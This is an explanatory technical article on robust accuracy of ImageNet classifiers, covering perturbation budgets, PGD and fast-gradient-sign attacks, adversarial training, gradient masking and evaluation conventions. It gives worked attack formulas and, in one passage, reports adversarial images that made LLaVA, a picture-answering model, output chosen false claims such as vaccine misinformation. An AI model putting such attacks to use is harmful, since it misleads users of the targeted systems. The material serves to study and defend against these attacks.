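# Robust accuracy of ImageNet classifiers under small L-infinity perturbations, and the public supply of robust pretrained models

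## What robust accuracy on ImageNet measures

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to cause an error. Most of the research concerns photographs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify an image, and researchers have since tried to measure this weakness and train networks that lack it. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under attack. It depends on how much the attacker may change each image and how well the attacker searches for changes that cause errors, so a percentage means little without those two facts.

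Much of this work uses ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It has about 1.28 million training images, according to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), and 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as the test set. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model gives the correct class its highest score. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) uses a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, with ordinary training. Its top-1 error is 23.85%, which is an accuracy of about 76%.

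Many ImageNet classes are closely related, especially the dog breeds, and a wrong answer is often a class similar to the correct one. The Inception v3 network in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) has a top-1 accuracy of 78.0%, but the correct class is among its five best guesses for 93.9% of images. Errors under attack show the same pattern. Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied images that an attacker had altered using one model and that then fooled another. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was among the top five classes for the unaltered image.

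### The budget

An attacker with no limits could paste in a different photograph, so every test fixes a budget. The usual one on ImageNet limits the L-infinity norm of the change $\delta$, which is the largest change to any single value in the image:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the L-infinity bound as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels change.

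A colour image at the usual ImageNet size is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Under a budget of 4/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the range. The change is largest when every value moves by the full 4 steps. On a scale where the range runs from 0 to 1, its Euclidean length is then

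$$\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0157 \times 388 \approx 6.1$$

Switching about 37 of the 150,528 values from fully off to fully on would be a change of the same length. A person would probably see those 37 specks, but a change of that length spread over the whole picture is very hard to see.

CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset on which researchers try out most defences, has 10 classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. The standard budget there is 8/255, so the largest allowed perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. An ImageNet attacker may change each value only half as much, but can make a total change 3.5 times as long.

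Researchers usually scale Euclidean budgets with image size. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) starts from 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and scales it roughly with the square root of the number of values, which gives 3 on ImageNet. L-infinity budgets are not scaled this way. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust models, applies 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier whatever its input size because the limit applies to each value independently, as the appendix to *RobustBench* (2020) explains. A model that reads 448 × 448 images therefore faces the same 4/255 as one that reads 224 × 224 images, although the largest permitted change has twice the Euclidean length. It is unclear whether this puts the model at a disadvantage. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) compared ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224 pixels and found that larger images were more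 robust at small budgets, but that their robustness fell more steeply at large ones. It tested image-cleaning defences such as JPEG compression, so the result may not apply to adversarially trained models.

### Why 4/255

Early ImageNet budgets were much larger. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) went up to 16/255, on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists a 2018 ImageNet defence with a budget of 0.031 (8/255), the same as for the CIFAR defences in that table. But *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used only 0.005, a little over 1/255, on a restricted version of ImageNet, compared with 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

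*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to giving a reason for the smaller figure. It says that researchers typically use smaller budgets when the attacker accepts any wrong answer, because such attacks are harder to defend against than those aiming for a particular wrong answer. It also reports that robust ImageNet models were difficult to train at large budgets. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason to avoid large budgets. At 16/255, all three training methods tested kept less than 8% accuracy, and the altered images seemed, on inspection, to contain parts of objects from other classes. Once a person can see the change, it is no longer obvious that the original label is correct.

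Neither argument favors 4 over 3 or 5, and the exact value looks like a convention that spread by copying. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) adopted the 4/255 setting of Shafahi and colleagues within months. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) still used 2/255 the next summer, also citing prior work. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then fixed 4/255 for the ImageNet leaderboard in *RobustBench*, relying on thresholds from the literature that are meant to be small enough to leave the true label unchanged. The CIFAR figure has a similar history. *SORA* (2026) keeps 8/255 for most of its datasets because previous work used it.

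*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors identify nearly all of the altered images. It also reports that gradient-based attacks become easier to detect as resolution rises. These findings concern whether an attack on a deployed system would go unnoticed, whereas robust accuracy measures only whether images are still classified correctly under attack. Croce and colleagues themselves treat robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

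### The definition, and why every reported figure is an upper bound

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the test images, $y_i$ the correct class of image $x_i$, and $f_c(x)$ the score that the model gives to class $c$. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\Big]$$

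The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An image counts as 0 if even one permitted $\delta$ makes the model misclassify it. Since $\delta = 0$ is permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly.

Some papers define robustness without reference to the correct class. Qin and colleagues, for example, call a network robust at an image if no permitted change alters its prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. A model that always answers "golden retriever" meets this definition on every image, yet its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 0.1%. Qin and colleagues do report accuracy in their experiments.

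Nobody can check the condition for every $\delta$. Even if each value may only change in whole steps, nine options for each of 150,528 values give a number of candidate images more than 140,000 digits long. There is no general shortcut either, because the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers instead run an attack, which is a search for one harmful change. A successful search shows that the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the changed image. But a harmful change may still exist if the search fails. For example, if a model is right on 700 of 1,000 images and an attack breaks 250 of them, the paper reports 45%, and the true figure is 45% or lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the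 same caveat about their own figures from AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses.

A network's measured robust accuracy can differ greatly between attacks. Qin and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with three attacks. Its accuracy was 57.94% under a weak attack, 55.26% under a strong one, and 49.79% under a third that tries each wrong class in turn. They skipped the third attack on ImageNet because looping over 1,000 classes can take several days even on 50 GPUs.

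The computation required also limits how many images are tested. Qin and colleagues used the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, while RobustBench uses a fixed random sample of 5,000. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.4 for 5,000, so small differences between papers that use different samples may be noise.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some images, that no perturbation within the budget causes a misclassification. They tend to miss many images that are in fact robust. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2019 result of 12% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a Euclidean budget of 3, which they equate with an L-infinity budget of roughly 2/255.

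### What the attacker can see

Robust accuracy on ImageNet normally assumes a white-box attacker, who can use the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can estimate some of the gradients by making small changes to the input and observing the output, as *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) explains. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the altered images on the original. Carlini and Wagner defend the white-box assumption as conservative but realistic because attacks using substitute models work.

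The choice of attack affects the measured robust accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported 46% accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network against a white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box attacks transferred from other models. Robust accuracy is defined over every permitted change, however the attacker finds it, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

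### One step of PGD

The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number $L(\theta, x, y)$ that is high when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on image $x$ with correct class $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

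where $g_i$ is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises with value $i$. If each $\delta_i$ must stay between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the sum is largest when every value moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient, so that $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The loss then rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This helps to explain how invisible changes do so much damage: each term is tiny, but there are 150,528 of them and they all push the same way.

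Taking that full step once is the fast gradient sign method. Real networks are not linear over the whole budget, though, so PGD takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. For example, a colour value that is 120 in the original image may range from 116 to 124. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget, where this value might be 122. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss. If the gradient is positive for this value, its sign is +1 whatever its size, and a step of 1 takes the value to 123. Two more steps in the same direction would take it to 125, so the projection sets it back to 124. The other 150,527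 values move at the same time by the same rule. PGD-20 repeats the gradient calculation, step and projection 20 times.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack: it pushes the image away from the correct class, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack picks a wrong class $r$ and goes down the loss for that class, so the sign of the step flips:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, r))\big)$$

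Both attacks can also use the raw class scores. For the untargeted attack, Qin and colleagues maximise $f_s - f_y$, where $s$ is the wrong class with the highest current score and can change between steps. For the randomly targeted attack, they maximise $f_r - f_y$, where $r$ is chosen at random and stays fixed. They found that score differences gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, and therefore a tighter bound. The untargeted attack matches the definition of robust accuracy, which counts any wrong class as an error. A randomly targeted attack is harder on ImageNet because the attacker must reach the chosen class and can't just switch the prediction to a similar one, such as another dog breed.

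PGD could get stuck on a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about how well PGD maximizes that particular loss, but it doesn't show that the loss is the right one to maximize. The drop in robust accuracy from 55.26% to 49.79% that Qin and colleagues got by trying each wrong class suggests that the choice of loss matters a good deal.

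### The objective of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to an image that most increases the loss under the current weights. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over images and their labels. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that make this average as small as possible. In practice, the trainer takes a small batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each, and updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data. It then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

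If the inner maximum were exact, a sufficiently small loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the model on the training images. PGD only approximates it, and a poor approximation can leave the model with no robustness. Qin and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps, then attacked each network with their strongest attack. The networks trained with one or two steps classified about 84% of unaltered images correctly, but the attack made them misclassify all of those images. Robust accuracy was 45.91% with four training steps and 46.14% with sixteen.

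Training with one or two steps produced a jagged loss surface around each image, which causes a short gradient attack to miss harmful changes that still exist. This is called gradient masking, and a tester who used only a weak attack could mistakenly think the network was robust. Going beyond four steps gained almost nothing in this experiment.

Every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass. Shafahi and colleagues estimate that training with $K$ steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, so even four steps make an ImageNet run take about five times as much.

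## Standard models and the first adversarially trained ones, 2014–2017

A standard ImageNet network loses almost all of its accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255, half the usual limit. The first papers to measure this accuracy reported much higher figures, largely because their attacks used few steps.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied it to ImageNet and found that it reduced accuracy to 31–37% at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They also used a variant that doesn't need the correct label and takes one full step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. An iterated version takes several steps of size 1/255, like PGD. Both versions succeed if the network gives any wrong answer, even if it isn't the target class. The table shows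 the accuracy of a standard Inception v3 under both versions and under an iterated attack that pushes away from the correct class.

| Attack on standard Inception v3 | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterated, away from correct class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

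All three rows give upper bounds for practically the same network, so the lowest figure in each column is the best estimate. At 4/255 that is 5.5%, whereas the second attack alone gave 28.1%. The second attack seems to have failed completely on some images. At 16/255 the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 28.8% of images and was its first prediction for 25.9%, so the attack usually either pushed the correct class out of the top five or left it in first place.

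Even 5.5% is probably too high, because the attack took so few steps. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ in pixel steps, which gives five steps at 4/255 and only two or three at 2/255. Shafahi and colleagues later ran 50 steps of untargeted PGD on a standard ResNet-50 at 2/255 and measured an accuracy of about 0.05%. Any change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so the network's robust accuracy at 4/255, the usual budget, can't be higher than that. ResNet-50 and Inception v3 are different networks, but the longer attack probably explains most of the gap between 23.3% and 0.05%.

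*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reports similar figures for a budget of 3.0, which is probably a Euclidean length and would then correspond to roughly 2/255. Twenty steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 0.13% and that of VGG16, an older network, from 73.36% to 0.35%. Using 100 steps made little difference. Having fewer and broader classes helped only slightly, as the ResNet-50 still fell from 98.01% to 4.74% on Restricted ImageNet.

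### Do better or larger standard models escape?

Accuracy on clean images rose a lot between 2012 and 2017, but robustness did not rise with it. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared 18 standard models, including AlexNet from 2012 (56.9% clean accuracy) and NASNet from 2017 (82.7%). They attacked the same 1,000 images on each model, excluding those the model already misclassified, and searched for the smallest budget at which an iterated attack succeeded. This budget shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the model's clean error rate, so more accurate models were generally easier to attack.

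One exception was a small MobileNet, a type of network designed for phones, which was among the most vulnerable of the 18 despite a clean accuracy of only 59.1%. Su and colleagues concluded that architecture affects robustness more than size does, although extra depth within a family such as the ResNets slightly increased the L-infinity change that an attack needed. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier varied the width of a standard Inception v3 from half to twice the normal number of filters and found that robustness peaked at an intermediate width.

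Much more training data did not help either. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with text from 400 million captioned images. It can classify ImageNet photographs "zero-shot", without training on ImageNet labels, by choosing the class whose description best fits the image. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested its L/14-336 version, which has a clean accuracy of 76.6%, about the same as a standard ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 0 on 1,000 random images under two 100-step attacks at 4/255. Allowing for sampling error, its true accuracy under those attacks is at most about 0.3%. It also scored 0 on five variants of ImageNet and on nine other datasets, including CIFAR-10, where its clean accuracy is 94.9%.

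CLIP's weakness carries over to systems that use it to process images. Wang and colleagues attacked a version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses a standard CLIP to process them. They chose six texts, such as false claims about vaccines, and tried to make the model output each one for ten photographs. They succeeded every time at 4/255. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP resisted the same attacks much better.

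DINOv2, another widely used model, learns image features without labels, and a separate classifier can then use those features. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) used white-box PGD to change the features as much as possible, without targeting a particular task, and describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable" to such attacks. This result isn't an ImageNet accuracy, but a classifier can hardly be reliable if small changes to an image can greatly change the features it uses.

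A larger study may seem to point the other way. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, evaluated 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, and fitted a line to its average over six kinds of attack:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

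The success rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in data. The fitted line falls from roughly 36% to 23% over the whole range, an increase in data of about 18,000 times. With each tenfold increase in model size, the success rate falls by 13.4 points. Models with more data also tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.59), so the trend with data partly reflects size. The largest DINOv2 had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%.

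These attacks were black-box, however, and had no limit on the size of the change. They included random perturbations, geometric masks laid over the photograph, added objects, blur and similar corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The study therefore doesn't test robustness to small white-box perturbations, which is a very different property. The DINOv2 family did best in Zimmerli and colleagues' tests, but *Robustness Tokens* found it easy to disrupt with gradients.

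### Training on single-step attacks

Before 2016, researchers had tested defences mainly on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues then brought adversarial training to ImageNet. Their attack took a single step towards the least likely class, so it needed only one gradient calculation per image.

Their method differs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, which came a year later and trains on attacked images alone. Kurakin and colleagues mixed clean and attacked images in every batch. With $m$ images in a batch, of which $k$ are attacked, the loss is

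$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{attacked}} L(x_i^{adv}, y_i)\Big)$$

They trained on batches of $m = 32$ images, of which $k = 16$ were attacked, and gave each attacked image a weight of $\lambda = 0.3$ relative to a clean one. The attacked images therefore carried only 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, of the total weight, which probably helps explain why the network lost so little clean accuracy. They drew a new perturbation budget between 0 and 16/255 for each image, because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. Training ran for about 150,000 batches on each of 50 machines.

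Accuracy at 4/255 against the attack used in training rose from 27.2% to 74.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points. A deeper version of the network reached 75.7% at 4/255 and lost 0.6 points on clean images.

| Attack on adversarially trained Inception v3 | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
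| Iterated, away from correct class | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

But an iterated attack towards the same class reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 7.5% at 4/255, compared with 5.5% for the standard network. Under the other iterated attack, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the standard one at every budget. By the best available estimate, adversarial training had added about two percentage points at 4/255.

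Kurakin and colleagues reported this failure. They also tried training on iterated attacks, but this took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. They suggested that robustness to so many kinds of change might need much larger models.

Adversarial training still seemed to offer some protection against black-box attackers, because iterated attacks rarely transferred from one network to another. Among images that fooled one standard Inception v3 at 16/255, 56% of those made with the fast gradient sign method also fooled a second copy with different initial weights, compared with 13% of those made with the iterated attack towards the least likely class. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore do better with single-step attacks, which the adversarially trained network appeared to resist.

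### Label leaking

In one version of the experiment, Kurakin and colleagues both trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images, 87.6% of images attacked at 4/255, and 88.7% at 8/255. Since true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, the attack must have been making images easier for the network to classify.

They call the cause label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the correct label to compute its single step, which changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on enough of these images can learn to recognise the pattern and read the label from it. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but incorrectly after an attack that did not.

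A step towards the least likely class depends only on the network's own output, so it does not leak the true label. A comparable network trained and tested with this attack scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.1% at 4/255. Leaking also disappeared with iterated attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied. When Kurakin and colleagues rechecked an adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than the leak removed.

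They advised researchers to stop using the true label in single-step tests and to use the network's predicted class instead. Using the predicted class did not work for training, however. In a shorter run, a network trained this way had 42.0% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at 4/255, compared with 39.0% for a network with no adversarial training. Training on steps towards the least likely class gave 75.1%, and towards a random class 75.4%. Random noise of the same size gave no benefit.

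### Why single-step training failed

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why a network could do so well against single-step attacks and so badly against multi-step ones. Single-step training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the loss at one attacked image. The network can make this loss equally small by becoming robust or through gradient masking.

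Several measurements suggest that masking had happened here. On a standard Inception v3, a single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a strong iterated attack reached. On the adversarially trained network from 2016, it reached only 7%. That network's average gradient was larger than before (0.17 against 0.10), so it had not simply become insensitive to its input. Instead, its gradients had become a poor indicator of which changes to the input were harmful.

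Tramèr and colleagues exposed the problem with a simple attack that moved every value by half the budget in a random direction, to get away from the distorted region around the image, then took one gradient step with the other half. At 16/256, practically the same as 16/255, the plain single step left the adversarially trained network with 73.4% accuracy. The random start cut this to 35.2% with no extra gradient calculation. Replacing the random half with a second gradient step was less effective, leaving 41.7%, so *Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes this network's local gradients as "worse than random directions".

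Protection against black-box attackers was also weaker than it had seemed. The network's accuracy fell to 59.2% under single-step and iterated attacks computed on other networks, compared with 73.4% under a single-step attack computed from its own gradients. White-box attackers know more and should do at least as well as black-box attackers, so lower accuracy under black-box attacks is a warning sign of gradient masking.

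### What ensemble adversarial training gained

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues chose at random for each batch whether to compute the single-step attack on the network being trained or on one of several standard networks with fixed weights. Distorting the gradients of the network being trained doesn't weaken attacks computed on the fixed networks, so it does less to reduce the training loss. The method adds little computation per batch, because researchers can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, but training took more batches to converge.

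They then attacked each finished model with images computed on networks not used in its training. The last column of the table shows the lowest accuracy under any of these transferred attacks at 16/256. Inception ResNet v2 is a larger network than Inception v3.

| Model and training | Clean | One step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
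| Inception v3, single-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

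Ensemble training with two fixed networks raised accuracy against transferred attacks by about 7 points over single-step training on both architectures. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points on the smaller network and 0.4 on the larger one. Adding a third fixed network gave almost no further gain against transferred attacks and made the model much less accurate against single-step attacks computed on the model itself, probably because training included fewer of those attacks.

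*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports no comparable gain against stronger white-box attacks. Error rates under iterated attacks, and under the single step with a random start, were similar to the earlier network's. For Inception v3, that earlier network had kept 35.2% accuracy with the random start and, in the 2016 tests at 16/255, 1.5% under the iterated attack. Gradient masking decreased, since the single step now reached 13% to 18% of the strongest loss found, but this mostly made the network's weakness easier to measure.

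A 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, was based on transferred attacks. Entrants submitted attacks and defences without seeing each other's models. The larger ensemble-trained network ranked first of 70 defences in the first development round, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images. Its developers then released the weights, and many finalists built on them. The defence that won the final also averaged 95.3%, but at least one attack cut its accuracy to 11.8%. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network.

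Even the gain against transferred attacks shrank as attacks improved. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22% at 16/255. They also report that others had since made training on multi-step attacks work on ImageNet, superseding their results.

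## Attacks with a random target class, 2018–2019

In 2018 researchers began to report ImageNet networks that resisted multi-step attacks. Most of the best-known figures came from randomly targeted attacks, which pick a random wrong class for each image and alter the image to make the model predict that class. Models can keep much higher accuracy under these attacks than under untargeted ones, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. One ResNet-152 from 2018 kept 42.6% accuracy at 16/255 against random targets, but only 7.5% against untargeted attacks.

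### Where the convention came from

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner studied only targeted attacks, looking for the smallest change that makes a network output a chosen wrong class. The size of that change depends on the class, so they reported three cases. The average case uses a class drawn at random. For the best and worst cases, they attacked every wrong class and kept the easiest and the hardest, respectively. Attacking 999 classes per image was too slow on ImageNet, so they took the easiest and hardest from a sample of 100.

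The choice of target class matters even on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with only nine wrong classes for each image. With one of the best loss functions tested, the average Euclidean length of the change to the image was 1.94 for the easiest class, 3.47 for a random class and 6.03 for the hardest. A random target therefore needed a change about 1.8 times as long as the easiest one. The ratio is probably larger on ImageNet, where a random class rarely resembles the correct one.

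Carlini and Wagner left out untargeted attacks, which they called less powerful. Their best case, which attacks every class and keeps the closest result, is almost equivalent to an untargeted attack. In a footnote, they describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of doing this. The ImageNet papers that later adopted random targets used the average case, in which the target class is random, but not the best case.

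The argument for random targets on ImageNet comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked nine recently published defences. For ImageNet they used 1,000 random test images, each with a random target class. They considered random targets a more meaningful test of an attack because an untargeted attack may only swap closely related classes, such as German shepherd and Doberman.

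Using a random target class makes sense for someone trying to break a defence. If an attacker can make the classifier output almost any chosen class, the defence has clearly failed, and nobody can dismiss the errors as confusion between dog breeds. Two of the nine defences claimed robustness on ImageNet, and the attacks reduced both to 0% accuracy. But a defender has to show that no attack works, and according to the published version of the paper, robustness to untargeted attacks is harder to show.

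Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed a defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* and used targeted attacks for all their ImageNet tests and all their adversarial training. They cited Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for the claim that accuracy under targeted attacks is much more meaningful on ImageNet than accuracy under untargeted attacks. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* cited both papers for its protocol, which a 2019 paper on adaptive training budgets took from *Feature Denoising*.

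### Two measures and how they relate

Papers from this period report two different measures of a randomly targeted attack. The target success rate is the share of images that the model assigns to the target class after the attack. Random-target accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly. The two don't add up to 100%, because an attack can push an image from its correct class into a third class. The model may also have misclassified the image before the attack.

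For any model and any randomly targeted attack,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{random-target accuracy} \;\le\; 100\% - \text{target success rate}$$

The first inequality holds because any attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The second holds because an image assigned to the target class is misclassified.

To see how large the gaps can be, imagine an ideal attacker who can reach any class that some permitted change would produce. Let $r$ be the number of wrong classes within reach for a given image. A single random target then succeeds with probability $r/999$, while an untargeted attack always succeeds if $r$ is at least 1. If the attacker draws $k$ different targets and needs only one of them to work, the probability of success is

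$$1 - \binom{999-r}{k}\Big/\binom{999}{k}$$

| Wrong classes within reach | 1 random target | 9 random targets | 100 random targets | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.7% | 65% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 61% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 100% |

If an attack can move an image into any of ten wrong classes, the image is not robust, but an attack on one random target class will still fail 99% of the time, and trying nine random targets will succeed only about 9% of the time. AutoAttack also uses nine targets per image, but it picks the wrong classes with the highest scores, which are much more likely to succeed. The 100 random classes that Carlini and Wagner sampled would include at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, but the easiest class only 10% of the time. The sampled best case on ImageNet therefore probably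 overstates how much change an attacker needs.

A weak untargeted attack can leave a classifier with higher accuracy than a strong targeted attack does, as happened when Kurakin and colleagues tested a standard Inception v3 in 2016. Random-target accuracy is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it is only certain to exceed measured untargeted accuracy if the untargeted attack is strong.

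The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many wrong classes are within reach in practice. Qin and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the first 1,000 test images. Their adversarially trained ResNet-152 classified 69.2% of the clean images correctly and 39.7% under the untargeted attack at 4/255. The random-target attack succeeded on 0.5% of images. If the attack were ideal, that success rate would be the average of $r/999$, which puts about five wrong classes within reach of the average image, or about eight for each of the 60.3% of images that were not robust. The estimate is shaky because it rests on five successful attacks, and the true average over all images could easily be anywhere between 2 and 12. Still, ten is a realistic value of $r$ for a non-robust image at this budget.

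A low target success rate doesn't mean that a network is accurate. For the same network, subtracting the 0.5% target success rate from 100% gives 99.5%, about 30 points above its accuracy on clean images. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack still counts as a success for the defence unless the network assigns it the target class.

### Adversarial Logit Pairing

Adversarial Logit Pairing, or ALP, adds a penalty to adversarial training. Logits are a model's raw class scores. For each training image $x_i$ and its attacked version $\tilde{x}_i$, the penalty grows with the difference between the two sets of scores:

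$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f(x_i),\, f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the usual classification loss on a batch of clean and attacked images, $m$ is the number of pairs, $L$ is a squared-error loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network only that a photograph of a cat and its attacked version are both cats. Kannan and colleagues also wanted the network to learn that the attacked image resembles that particular photograph.

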